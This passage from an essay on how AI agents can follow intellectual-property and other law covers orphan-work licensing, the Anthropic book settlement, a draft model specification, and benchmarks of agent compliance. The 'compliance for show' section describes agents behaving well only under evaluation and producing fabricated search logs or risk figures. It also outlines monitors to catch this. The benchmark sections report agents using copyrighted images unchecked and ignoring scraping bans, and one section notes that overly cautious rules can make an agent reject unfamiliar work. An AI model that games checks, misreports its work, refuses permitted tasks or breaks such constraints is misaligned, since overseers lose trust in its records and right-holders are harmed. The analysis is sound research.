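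The user first deposits roughly what an ordinary licence would cost. An owner who comes forward and is ready to negotiate can ask the government to cancel the licence. According to the official outline on Japanese Law Translation, the use must then stop, the owner may collect the compensation, and nobody can use the new system for that work again. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a liability rule applies until the owner comes forward, and then a property rule applies again.

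One of the 793 comments that the Agency for Cultural Affairs (2025) received on its draft rules objected to letting people use a work merely because its owner had not answered. The agency replied that the system would pay owners for uses they might never have known anyone wanted. That argument is good for a forgotten blog post but weaker for a photographer who misses the request during three weeks in hospital. The photographer can cancel the licence afterwards, but cancellation is a serious risk to a user who has printed a booklet, because the user might have to stop selling copies it has already paid for.

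Officials expected few applications. Each one costs ¥13,800, according to CRIC's *確認等事務規程の説明資料*, the rules of the Tokyo copyright centre that checks applications. CRIC's *２０２６年度 事業計画書・収支予算書* (2026), its plan for the year to March 2027, budgets ¥497,000 in fees, or about 36 applications, against costs of ¥1.28 million. No count of licences under the new system was known as of early December 2026. In October 2026, the Agency for Cultural Affairs (2026) invited bids for a study of how to reform the procedures for both licences.

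None of these official licences would cover the booklet. British and Canadian licences are valid only in the country that grants them, and Japan's cannot authorise sales in Kansas or Bavaria. This limit probably explains some of the low uptake, since anything online or for export needs permission in many countries.

### When there are too many owners to ask

A library that wants to put a million books online may be able to find most of the owners but cannot negotiate with all of them. Amer and Weston treat this as a separate problem from orphan works, because the obstacle is the number of permissions needed rather than a lack of information.

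Since the 1960s, the Nordic countries have used extended collective licensing to license works whose owners are unknown or numerous. A collecting society that represents many owners of one kind of work, such as books, agrees a licence with a user. The law then extends the licence to owners of the same kind of work who never joined the society. These owners can claim payment and usually withdraw their works. Norway's National Library has used such an agreement to show readers in Norway about 250,000 books published up to 2000, without searching for each author.

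France tried a related system in 2012 for twentieth-century books no longer on sale. The national library listed the books in a public database, and if nobody objected within six months, a collecting society could license digital editions. Two writers, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the system, and in November 2016 the EU's Court of Justice found that it conflicted with EU copyright law. The Court accepted that an author can consent by staying silent, but only after actually learning of the planned use and how to prevent it. France had not made sure that each author received this information. The Court also held that authors must be able to end the use without the publisher's agreement.

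The judgment makes it hard to treat a public notice as consent. A 2019 directive nonetheless gave extended licensing a new legal basis in Europe. Member states may allow it where asking owners individually would be too burdensome, if the society is representative, publicises the licence and lets owners opt out at any time. Germany has allowed such licences since 2021. In the United States, Amer and Weston recommended a pilot programme for books and photographs, but the Copyright Office told Congress in 2017 that the groups involved disagreed too much for it to go ahead.

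Under extended licensing, users don't have to search for individual owners before using a work, and they rely on the society to pay the owners later. This makes sense for a national library, which needs a whole collection, but less sense for the company that wants ten photographs for a booklet, because it can easily choose other pictures.

Patents have collective licences too, although membership is voluntary. Many companies hold patents on technology used in the sensor's Bluetooth link. Members of the Bluetooth industry group license one another, without royalties, under the patents a product needs to follow the standard. The sensor company can join and put its product through the group's approval process instead of negotiating with each member. The licence doesn't cover outsiders' patents or the company's salt correction.

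### What Anthropic paid for taking books first

The largest test of acting first and paying later involved Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude. It had downloaded more than seven million copies of books, many of them duplicates, from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then settled with the authors and publishers for $1.5 billion.

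*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 20 July, covers 482,460 works. Anthropic pays about $3,000 for each, before costs and lawyers' fees are deducted, which is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. If a copy of each book had cost $20, Anthropic could have bought them all for less than $10 million, under 1% of the settlement, although scanning them would have cost extra. The owners gave up claims about past copying for AI training, but they granted no licence and kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything the company did from 25 August 2025.

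To find owners, the administrator in this case combined lists from authors' groups and more than 170 publishers with Copyright Office records, book databases and web searches. For 99.5% of the works, it sent possible owners a notice that did not bounce, and by April 2026 people had claimed 91.3% of the works. The administrator's estimated expenses were about $15 million, or $31 a work, including advertising and handling claims. By comparison, Cornell had spent $146 a book on searches that mostly failed.

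Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of books. The settlement covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon number and whose owners had registered the copyright in time, and such owners are easy to trace. They also had a reason to answer letters, because they could receive $3,000. Still, a company that copies half a million registered books cannot plausibly claim that there were too many owners to contact. Owners of unregistered books got nothing from the settlement, however much of their work the company had copied, so an AI henchman would choose to copy unregistered books.

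### Letting an agent buy the licence

Website owners have begun to publish licence terms that software can read. In September 2025, a group of internet companies and publishers launched Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets owners state whether AI systems may use their pages for free, in return for attribution, or for a fee per visit or per answer. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, introduced a system that lets owners quote a price to visiting AI programs, which can then accept it.

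These systems mostly sell the right to read pages or train models on them, but the company needs the right to print a photograph. An older standard is more useful here because it lets photographers store links in an image file to their licence terms and to whoever sells the licence. An agent that finds such a file can contact the seller directly. It must still check that the seller owns the picture, since anyone can write a link into a file, and it can't assume that a file without terms is free to use. The old farm prints have no such data. Machine-readable terms make it easier to deal with owners who want buyers to find them, but they don't help with orphan works.

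The agent also needs authority to buy. Under the electronic transactions laws of most American states, software can form a contract even if no person has looked at the terms. The company might therefore have to honour whatever its agent accepts, so the founder should set limits before the agent writes to anyone. For the booklet, the limits might allow non-exclusive print licences for the United States and Germany, for up to $100 a picture and $2,000 in total. They might forbid automatic renewal and any promise to cover the seller's legal costs.

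Sellers also want evidence of this authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a digital record of what the agent may buy and under what conditions. Such a record can show that the founder approved the payment, but not that the newspaper owns the photograph.

### The forty photographs

For the five photographs of unclear status, the agent must first find out whether there is anything to license. Suppose two of them appeared in a county fair programme in 1948 and nobody renewed the copyright, so it has expired in the United States. In Germany, copyright in an anonymous work normally ends seventy years after publication, which here means the end of 2018. The company can print both. The agent finds no date or publication for the other three and treats them as orphan works.

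| Photographs | What the agent found | In the booklet? | Licence cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Owner agreed | Yes | $600 |
| 3 | Owner refused | No | None |
| 2 | Copyright has expired | Yes | None |
| 3 | Status still uncertain | No | None |
| 10 | No owner found | No | None |

The booklet goes to the printer with 24 of the 40 photographs. Under the American proposal, a US edition could have had 37. The company would have filed notices for the other 13 and owed perhaps $50 for each one whose owner appeared, or $650 at most. The public loses 13 pictures of farm life, and no owner gains anything from their absence. The present law causes this loss, but the agent can't undo it by acting as if Congress had passed the bill.

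A separate German edition might include more photographs. If an anonymous photographer took a picture in 1950 and nobody published it, German copyright may already have ended, because the seventy years can run from the picture's creation. American copyright in the same picture could last until the end of 2070. The company would need a German lawyer to confirm this, and the advice would probably cost more than new photographs.

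### When an owner appears later

An unknown owner can still come forward even if the company leaves out the orphans. Suppose that three months after the launch, a man writes that his father, a freelancer, took one of the four photographs the newspaper licensed and never sold his copyright. If that is true, the newspaper had no right to license the photograph, and the company has infringed without knowing it.

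The agent should tell the founder at once, pause printing and sales of the booklet, and ask the man for evidence, such as the negative or a letter between his father and the newspaper. It should keep every file and log, because a court may need them. Pausing a booklet for a few days does little harm, so the agent can do it before checking the claim. If somebody sends a letter about a patent on the sensor, the agent should quickly compare the patent with the product before deciding whether to stop sales. If it stopped sales after every such letter, anyone could shut down a rival by sending one.

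If the claim is valid, the sensor company must stop using the photograph unless the son agrees. An official licence could have allowed the company to continue without his agreement, depending on the country. A British licence is meant to give users certainty for its whole term, but a user in Japan must stop once the government cancels the licence. The company has no official licence, so the son can refuse even if 3,000 booklets remain unsold.

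The company also owes the son for the copies it has sold. The $75 it paid the newspaper is a reasonable first offer, but he can ask for more. The founder has to approve any settlement, because authority to buy licences does not include authority to settle legal claims. The company may be able to recover the money from the newspaper if the newspaper guaranteed that it owned the picture, but the son shouldn't have to wait for that.

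Finally, the agent corrects the credit in any later edition, tells the newspaper and the printer, and updates any registry or public notice that names the wrong owner, so that the next user writes to the right person. If other copies of the agent share its notes, they need the correction too. The agent should also ask the newspaper for the contracts behind the other three photographs it licensed, since the same freelancer may have taken them.

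## Writing the specification

A specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave that developers use to train, instruct or judge the system. Developers can write legal constraints into it as a closed list of laws, a general duty to obey the law, or a procedure for finding constraints and deciding what to do about them.

### A closed list of laws

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) tried a closed list on chatbots. They chose five categories of legal risk: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of a vulnerable person. They then picked articles of penal law for each category by hand. The confidential information category, for example, includes an article of the French Penal Code that punishes professionals who reveal secrets entrusted to them. A classifier first sorts each request into the categories. The chatbot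 then answers, criticises its answer against the relevant articles, and writes a new one.

The method was tested on 1,000 requests designed to provoke harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 62.3% of them at first and to 3.6% after revision. Constitutional AI, an older method in which a model revises its answers according to general written principles, reduced the rate to 14.5%. For the weaker Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 80.6% to 21.8% with the newer method and to 29.5% with Constitutional AI. The statutes may not account for all of the improvement, because the instruction to revise also ruled out anything harmful or unethical, even in fiction.

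Some early answers were "overly strict, almost rude", so Delage and colleagues told the models to be kind and polite, which addressed the tone. Their test used only requests meant to cause trouble, so it could not show whether the method also makes a model refuse lawful requests.

A request that fits none of the five categories gets no legal articles. Delage and colleagues leave this problem for later work, and they drew their 1,000 requests only from those that fit a category. The categories cover about 80% of the collection, and the rest includes requests about assisted murder, which criminal law covers. If the sensor company asked such a system to lay out a booklet of unmarked photographs, the request would match no category, and the model would receive no copyright statute.

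A longer list has the same weakness. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an agent that checks texts against thirteen legal instruments, ranging from Canadian federal statutes to documents of the city of Trois-Rivières. Software splits the instruments into 847 passages and finds the three closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?" A language model summarises those three passages and is given that same summary each time it scores a text from 0 to 1. If a text scores 0.80 or less, the agent rewrites it up to three times, then passes it to a human reviewer if it still fails. The agent correctly classified all 15 texts in its test, but with so few texts, its true error rate could still be as high as 18%.

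Suppose the sensor company submits a plan to start selling in Germany before registering there. The thirteen instruments do not include German electronics law. The top score goes to a text with "no identifiable violation", so the plan could pass because nothing in the summary forbids it. The model might have learned the German rule in training, or it might answer that there is too little information, which the design allows. Even a Quebec rule could go unnoticed, because a summary of three passages leaves out most of the other 844.

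A lawyer can read a closed list in an afternoon, and an outsider can check whether an agent followed it. Closed lists suit acts that are almost always illegal and easy to recognise, such as forgery. But it is dangerous to treat everything off the list as permitted.

### A general duty to obey the law

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's specification for its models, stated the duty in one line: "Comply with applicable laws." *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists this among the platform rules, which rank above anything a business or a user tells the model.

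OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Obedience to law is not one of the five, but the values are headings for more detailed rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

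In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal. It wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than decide for themselves what would be best for the world.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the intended values and behaviour of Anthropic's models, relies more on judgement. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) described the current version, released in January 2026, as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping to make bioweapons. The January text includes following relevant laws among the habits of a conscientious professional. It also says that Claude should refuse to help a business act illegally against its own users, and that conscience should be a backstop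 where the law would allow something terrible. The first constitution, from 2023, borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The revised one does not incorporate such texts, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use law in designing AI systems.

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

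A general duty to obey the law covers German packaging law even if nobody at the developer has heard of it, and it needs no rewriting when the law changes. It also covers work that nobody planned for. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a startup whose founder leaves three agents to work unsupervised. One copies material from websites, another searches patents for product ideas, and a third prepares forecasts for investors. Their work involves websites' terms of service, other people's patents and the law on misrepresentation, all of which the general duty covers in a single sentence.

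But that sentence gives no guidance on how hard to search or what to do when in doubt. An agent facing a 7.9% chance of a missed patent could honestly read "comply with applicable laws" as forbidding the launch, or as forbidding only breaches it knows about.

### A duty to search, estimate, choose and record

A procedural duty tells the agent what to do while it is still unsure which constraints apply. The agent must look for them in a set way, estimate the residual legal risk, compare it with a limit and write down its reasons. The three approaches handle the sensor company's problems differently:

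| Situation | Closed list | General duty | Procedural duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder wants to backdate an engineer's notes | Refuses, if forgery is on the list | Refuses | Refuses |
| German packaging law applies, but nobody thought of it | Misses it | Covers it, if the agent thinks to look | Makes the agent look for unfamiliar kinds of rule |
| There is a 7.9% chance of a missed patent | Has no answer | Leaves the agent to decide | Compares the risk with a ceiling |
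| A search finds no owner for a photograph | Names copyright law, but not this copyright | Leaves the agent to decide | Leaves the photograph out if the remaining risk is too high |

The procedure takes longer to write and more effort to follow, and its estimates are rough. An agent can also complete the steps without thinking them through. The procedure makes most sense alongside a short list of forbidden acts, so that an agent can refuse to forge a document, for example, without first estimating probabilities.

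### Specifications as incomplete contracts

Even a careful procedure will have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares these gaps to those in contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. No contract covers everything that might happen, because the parties cannot foresee every event, extra terms take time and money to negotiate, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Instructions for an AI system are incomplete for similar reasons.

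Suppose somebody hires a worker to carry boxes across a room with a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Law and custom add unwritten terms to the worker's contract but not to the robot's reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to fill in such terms, as people do. On this view, developers should stop trying to write a complete specification and put more effort into how the agent handles gaps.

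Legal interpretation offers several methods for this, and Kolt and colleagues mention reasoning from earlier cases, applying standard rules for reading texts, and asking what a rule is for. Suppose the specification says, "Do not copy a photograph without the right-holder's permission." The agent plans to trace the owner of an unmarked print with an image search, which means uploading a copy. Read literally, the rule forbids the search, even though it might find the person whose permission the agent needs. The rule's purpose is to protect right-holders, so the agent can reasonably infer an exception for trying to find them. If it records that reading, other copies of the agent can follow it as a precedent. The agent must still check that copyright law allows the upload, because its permission to fill gaps in the developer's specification does not let it add exceptions to a statute.

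Parties to a contract who disagree about a gap can go to court, and the prospect of losing discourages far-fetched readings. An AI agent interpreting its own specification lacks this deterrent because no judge reviews its reading. Kolt and colleagues note that human agents sometimes have a legal duty to ask their principals for clarification, and a specification can impose the same duty.

### Four choices before drafting

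Kolt and colleagues list decisions that a developer must make before an agent can follow the law, and four of them affect the wording of the specification. The first is jurisdiction, meaning which country's law applies. The options include the law of the place where the agent's server, developer, user or affected people are. For the sensor, the server's location would be a poor guide. If the agent ran on a computer in Ireland, Irish law would not cover patents in Kansas, and a principal could choose which law applied by choosing a data centre. It makes more sense to apply the law of the places where the effects occur, which are wherever the company makes, ships or sells the sensor and wherever its customers live.

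When several countries' rules apply, the agent can usually obey the strictest, but not if one country demands what another forbids. For example, an American court might order the company to keep all its records while German privacy law requires it to delete farmers' old location data. The agent should delete nothing and ask a lawyer, since it can delete the data later but can't bring it back.

The developer also has to choose which areas of law the specification covers. A specification limited to criminal law would be short, but it would leave out most of the sensor's problems, because patent infringement is not a crime in the United States. Covering every area adds many minor duties, which the developer can handle by varying how much risk the agent may take in each area.

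Choosing an interpretive method is harder. California's law on connected devices accepts a preset password as reasonable security in some cases if it is unique to each device. An agent that looked only at those words could use each sensor's serial number as its password, even though the sensor broadcasts that number over Bluetooth for anyone nearby to read. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), an agent that optimises for the letter of the law will find such loopholes, but one that follows its spirit needs moral and social judgement. The paper sees this as a problem for proponents of law-following agents, who had hoped that law would be easier to specify than values.

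This is a serious problem for contested laws, but no one needs a moral theory to see that a password is meant to keep out people who weren't given it. The agent also doesn't need its own legal philosophy if it predicts what an honest court would decide. It would interpret laws as local judges do, keeping close to the text in the United States, where many judges now do so, and giving more weight to a law's purpose in Germany.

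Finally, the developer chooses between formal guarantees, which prove that software cannot do a certain thing, and probabilistic ones, which limit how often it fails. Programmers could prove that no file reaches the printer unless a rights log contains a licence for every copyrighted picture in it. Whether those licences are valid would still be a matter of probability. The log contained a licence for the freelancer's photograph, for example, but it came from a newspaper that did not own the picture.

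### A model specification

The draft below combines a short list of forbidden acts with a general duty and a procedure. Its numbers are only illustrative. Mowshowitz's main criticism of OpenAI's new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. The tests after each clause therefore include hard cases for that clause.

> **1. Absolute prohibitions.** The agent obeys the law. It never commits or assists fraud, forgery, bribery, unlawful violence or the destruction of evidence, even if its principal orders it to. It never knowingly breaches any other constraint unless the law excuses the breach. It never avoids information to stay ignorant of a constraint.

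The founder asks the agent to backdate an engineer's notes so that the company seems to have used its salt correction before a competitor applied for a patent. The agent refuses without searching for anything. It also refuses to print the three photographs that the newspaper would not license, even if the founder sets aside $10,000 for damages.

The word "knowingly" leaves a gap. If the agent thinks a patent is 90% likely to cover the sensor, it does not strictly know, so the specification also needs limits on risk. There is another gap when a government has made atrocities legal. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, so a developer should add those acts to the list whatever the local law says.

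> **2. Risk ceilings.** Before acting, the agent estimates the probability that the action breaches a constraint, ignoring the chance of being caught. It does not act if that probability is above the ceiling for that type of harm. It may reclassify an action only into a stricter category. It counts all batches of a product as one launch.

| Type of harm | Ceiling | Test on the sensor |
|---|---|---|
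| Death or serious injury | No estimate is enough, so the agent needs proof that a recognised safety procedure was followed | Battery ships only with its transport test summary |
| A loss that money can repair | 2% | Redesigned sensor passes at 1%, original fails at 7.9% |
| A minor breach that an authority can have corrected | 10% | A 5% chance of registering in the wrong German equipment category passes |

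The ceilings are stricter for graver harms, for the reasons given earlier. But no developer could test enough cases to confirm that an agent stays below a tiny percentage for deaths. Lithium batteries must pass United Nations tests before transport, and their makers must provide a summary of the results, so the agent can ask for that summary instead.

The estimate must also depend on the action, not on who requests it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that has learned that men are more likely to commit violent crimes and therefore denies a man a request it would grant a woman. This refusal could itself violate discrimination law.

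> **3. Minimum search.** Before it makes, sells, publishes or ships anything, or collects personal data, the agent lists the countries, features and activities involved and searches for constraints on each. It lists the sources it will check before it starts searching, and stops only when it has met its stopping rule. It searches more thoroughly when the possible harm is greater.

The agent can ask a manufacturer for a price without searching for patents, but it must search before ordering ten prototypes, since even making them could infringe a patent. A full search would be wasteful for a design that the company may drop next week. Under the last sentence of the clause, the agent can run a quick search before ordering the prototypes and a full one before sales begin.

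> **4. When the search finds nothing.** The agent treats an empty result as evidence that the action is lawful, not as permission to act. It reports the sources it searched, the date of the search, and the remaining probability that the action breaks a law it did not find. If it cannot estimate that probability, it uses the highest plausible figure. If the probability is above the ceiling, the agent changes the plan, waits, or leaves out the part in doubt.

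After its searches find nothing, the agent goes ahead with the redesigned sensor, where the risk is 1%, but leaves out the ten photographs without a known owner, where the risk is still 76%.

New kinds of activity are harder to judge. Suppose the founder wants the app to recommend crop insurance to farmers whose soil is dry. The agent has no data on how often such features break the rules on selling insurance, so the highest plausible rate is far above any ceiling. With this clause alone, the agent would reject almost anything unfamiliar, and it therefore needs a way to replace a pessimistic guess with an answer.

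> **5. When to ask.** The agent asks a question when the answer could change what it does and is worth the time and money needed to get it. It asks its principal about facts and money, a lawyer about the meaning of a rule, a regulator about that regulator's own rules, and a right-holder for permission. It does not treat silence as permission. While it waits, it continues with work that does not depend on the answer.

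For the insurance feature, the agent writes to the insurance regulator and launches the app without the feature in the meantime. The booklet is harder if the printer needs the files on Friday and the uncle's heirs have not yet replied about their twelve photographs. The founder says, "Print it, I'll take responsibility," but that doesn't replace the heirs' permission. The agent can instead ask the founder whether to pay for a later printing slot or print the booklet without the twelve pictures.

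> **6. Records.** Before acting, the agent records what it searched, what it rejected and why, the probabilities it used and whom it asked. It records doubts as carefully as reasons to proceed. Its principal and an independent checker can read the record. The agent deletes personal data it no longer needs, unless the law requires it to keep the data.

The agent estimated a 10% chance that a court would treat a temperature sensor in the handle as equivalent to one in the tip. The founder may want that note removed, because a patent owner's lawyers could demand it in a lawsuit. If the agent removed it, the remaining record would mislead any lawyer who later relied on it. The rule's drawback is that some customers will prefer an agent that keeps no such notes. The deletion rule matters for the search in Salina, where the agent may have collected the addresses of two hundred possible heirs and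 needed only three.

> **7. Repair.** If the agent learns that it may have breached a constraint, it tells its principal, pauses what it can without much disruption, and checks. If it finds a breach, it takes no further part in the activity until the right-holder or the law allows it to continue. It also proposes compensation and corrects every record and every copy of itself that relied on the same mistake.

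Suppose the 1% risk comes true, and two years after the launch a patent office grants a patent on the combination of old methods in the redesigned sensor. The correction is software, so the company can replace it with an update once the agent has searched for patents on the replacement. The clause is harder to apply if the founder's lawyer believes the patent is invalid and the founder wants to keep selling while contesting it. If the agent thinks an honest court would probably uphold the patent, it stops processing orders, but it doesn't lock the founder out of the shop or write to the patent's owner without telling the founder. The founder can go on selling without the agent, and would have to answer for it in court.

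### Laws that nobody meant to enforce fully

O'Keefe and colleagues liken automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law, as with traffic rules. They discuss research on replacing selective enforcement of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, with automated monitoring. This would routinely enforce rules that authorities now rarely enforce, even where legislators never intended to apply them so aggressively. Kolt and colleagues add that most laws are designed around human limits and partial enforcement. A self-driving car that always obeyed the speed limit would not exceed it even to get someone to hospital in an emergency.

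Suppose the founder wants to email forty German farmers who tried the prototype. Many small companies would just write to them. An agent that applied the GDPR in full would first check the legal basis for keeping each address, whether each farmer had received a privacy notice, and how long the company had promised to keep the data.

Part of the reply is that much of the burden of compliance is paperwork, and an agent can prepare forty privacy notices in a minute. The law also allows excuses, such as necessity in an emergency, and an agent that follows the law can use them. The 10% ceiling for minor breaches leaves room for honest mistakes. An agent that declines to help also doesn't fine anyone or stop the founder from sending the email personally, though that freedom will shrink as agents take over more of a company's work.

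None of this helps when an agent knows that an action would break a pointless rule, and the objection is strong in that case. A developer could let agents ignore laws that officials never enforce, but the agents would then be estimating the odds of getting caught, as an AI henchman does, and a private company would in effect decide which laws apply. It would be better to use the agents' records. If they show that an old labelling rule keeps stopping harmless sales, companies can take that evidence to the agency or legislature that can repeal it. Until it is repealed, the rule burdens the public more than it did when people quietly ignored it.

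### Compliance for show

Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while it is being evaluated but behaves differently once oversight weakens. The warning draws on experiments in which models recognised they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour. The change may also not show in an agent's written reasoning, which can leave out the steps that mattered.

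A procedure gives an agent more to fake than a list does. The agent could decide to launch, then produce a search log and a risk estimate of 1.9% to justify the decision. It need not be planning to deceive anyone, because developers who reward agents for records that look thorough will get such records. Kolt and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Canadian compliance agent shows how this might happen. When a privacy policy scores too low, the agent rewrites it, and the new version passes if it scores above 0.80, even if the company handles its customers' data exactly as before.

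Hernandez Delgado proposes three remedies: a benchmark that detects whether an agent's compliance depends on the situation, training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's picture of itself, and monitoring and restrictions after release. The last is the most dependable because it can work even if the agent is not sincere. For the booklet, a separate system could hold the licences and release files to the printer, and the company's bank could enforce the spending limit. A checker could compare the agent's search log with the patent database's query records to expose any search the agent logged but never ran.

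These controls would not catch an agent that ran real searches with keywords it expected to fail. Its log would match the database's record, and only someone who already knew which patents it should have found could detect the problem.

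## Testing whether agents behave this way

A developer with a good specification still has to test whether agents follow it. Since late 2025, researchers have tested several of the behaviors such a specification requires, such as checking whether a picture is under copyright, admitting that no authority fits, asking for missing facts and keeping to rules under pressure. Agents did badly on most of these tests, although many of the models are now old.

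### Choosing pictures for a website

Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) ran the test closest to the farm photographs, *Copyright-Bench*. They gave agents running 11 models three commercial jobs: choosing the main picture for a hiking website, a picture to print on T-shirts and caps, and a cover for a presentation to investors. Each agent had 200 photographs to choose from. Half were public domain pictures from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted stock photographs that looked much the same. None had a watermark, but the agent could open each picture's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it, and read a copyright notice there, so it could do every job lawfully.

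With a neutral request, the best agent, running Claude 4.5 Opus, chose a copyrighted picture in about 38% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. If it either checked properly or picked at random in each run, it checked in only about a quarter of them. When the request mentioned copyright law, the share of runs in which it chose a copyrighted picture fell to about 11%. So the agent was able to check but usually didn't unless the request mentioned copyright.

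People without legal training did the same jobs. They chose a copyrighted picture about 36% of the time after the neutral request, and almost never when the request mentioned copyright. The second rate is uncertain because only about 44 of the 176 people received that request. Apparently one of them chose a copyrighted picture, so the true rate could be as high as 10%, close to the best agent's rate.

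When told not to worry about copyright, Llama-4-Scout, a model that anyone can download, chose copyrighted pictures in about 66% of runs, up from 50%. Claude 4.5 Opus's rate fell from 38% to about 20%. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may make models like Claude more careful.

They also read the records of 100 violations. In about 45% of them, the agent never opened the metadata. In another 25%, it opened the metadata but used a copyrighted picture anyway. Some of these agents lost track of which pictures they had ruled out. Others assumed that the user already had the rights to anything in the project folder, which would be wrong for the founder's farm photographs.

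In one version of the test, Hui and colleagues removed the copyright notices. Of all these tests, this version comes closest to testing a constraint that no registry lists. The table shows how often four of the agents chose a copyrighted picture for the website.

| Model | Neutral request, with notices | Neutral request, notices removed | Copyright mentioned, with notices | Copyright mentioned, notices removed |
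|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 42.1% | 12.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 39.2% | 46.8% | 11.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 14.6% | 19.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6% | 68.2% | 24.2% | 45.5% |

The figures in the last column are suspiciously good. Without notices, an agent that could not tell the pictures apart would be wrong half the time, but GPT-5.2 was wrong in only 14.5% of runs. The file names probably gave it a clue that an unmarked print from an estate sale would not. One agent invented a file called "nps_150.jpg", which suggests that the National Park Service pictures had names like that.

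The scoring also penalizes the right response to uncertainty. An agent completes a job only by submitting a picture, so it would fail if it declined because it couldn't establish who owned any of the pictures. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, and their rates may be quite different.

*ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six agents, some with slightly newer models, on another constraint that an agent has to look for. Many websites forbid automated copying, either in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should not access. An agent tracing a photographer through digitised newspapers would often encounter these bans. When given neutral requests, the agents complied with them less than 5% of the time.

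### When none of the options is right

An agent that has read a hundred court decisions must be able to report that none of them settles its question. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must pick that case's holding (the point of law it decided) from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and for 1,670 of the 5,314 passages replaced the correct holding with a similar one from a different case.

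When the correct holding was missing, the six generative models, which answer by writing text, still picked a wrong one in between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of passages where the correct one was missing, but it also answered "none" in 26% of passages where the correct one was there. A small model called Qwen3-8B picked a wrong holding less often, in 22% of passages, but only because it answered "none" most of the time, whether or not that was right.

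Demir therefore scores a system by both kinds of error:

k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

An unnecessary review sends a person to check a passage whose correct holding was on the list. Gemini alone made 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews per 100 passages. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4 and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7. If an unnecessary review counts as one point and a wrong citation as k points, a lower total is better. Gemini alone is slightly better when k is 1 (21.4 points to 22.1), but Gemini with the decision model is much better when k is 5 (59.7 points to 95.0).

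These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better. The task is also easier than the sensor company's, because the models knew "none" was a possible answer and had only five holdings to rule out.

### Asking for the facts that matter

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for the information a decision needs. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, and left some facts out of the agent's records. Software playing the person in charge had the missing facts but answered only specific questions. An agent that asked "Any other constraints?" learned nothing useful, but one that asked "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" could learn of a deadline that changed the best route.

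For each missing fact, they calculated the most an agent could lose by planning without it, even with the safest plan. This measure is similar to the regret in the carpet example. They also added facts that sounded just as important but left the best plan unchanged, such as a deadline for a vehicle that would be back in time anyway.

The agents' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks when they had to ask for facts, and on 5% to 28% when they were given every fact. Three of the four models learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the ones that didn't. The fourth asked almost no questions. Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned no more of the facts that mattered than of the ones that didn't.

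The agents recovered partly because someone rejected their bad plans and let them try again. A company that infringes a patent may get no warning until the owner sues, so an agent's first plan is a better guide than its later ones to how it would act under the law. Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the person in charge. After a wrong plan, 43% of these people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Tests that rely on simulated users may make asking look easier than it is.

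### Keeping to rules under pressure

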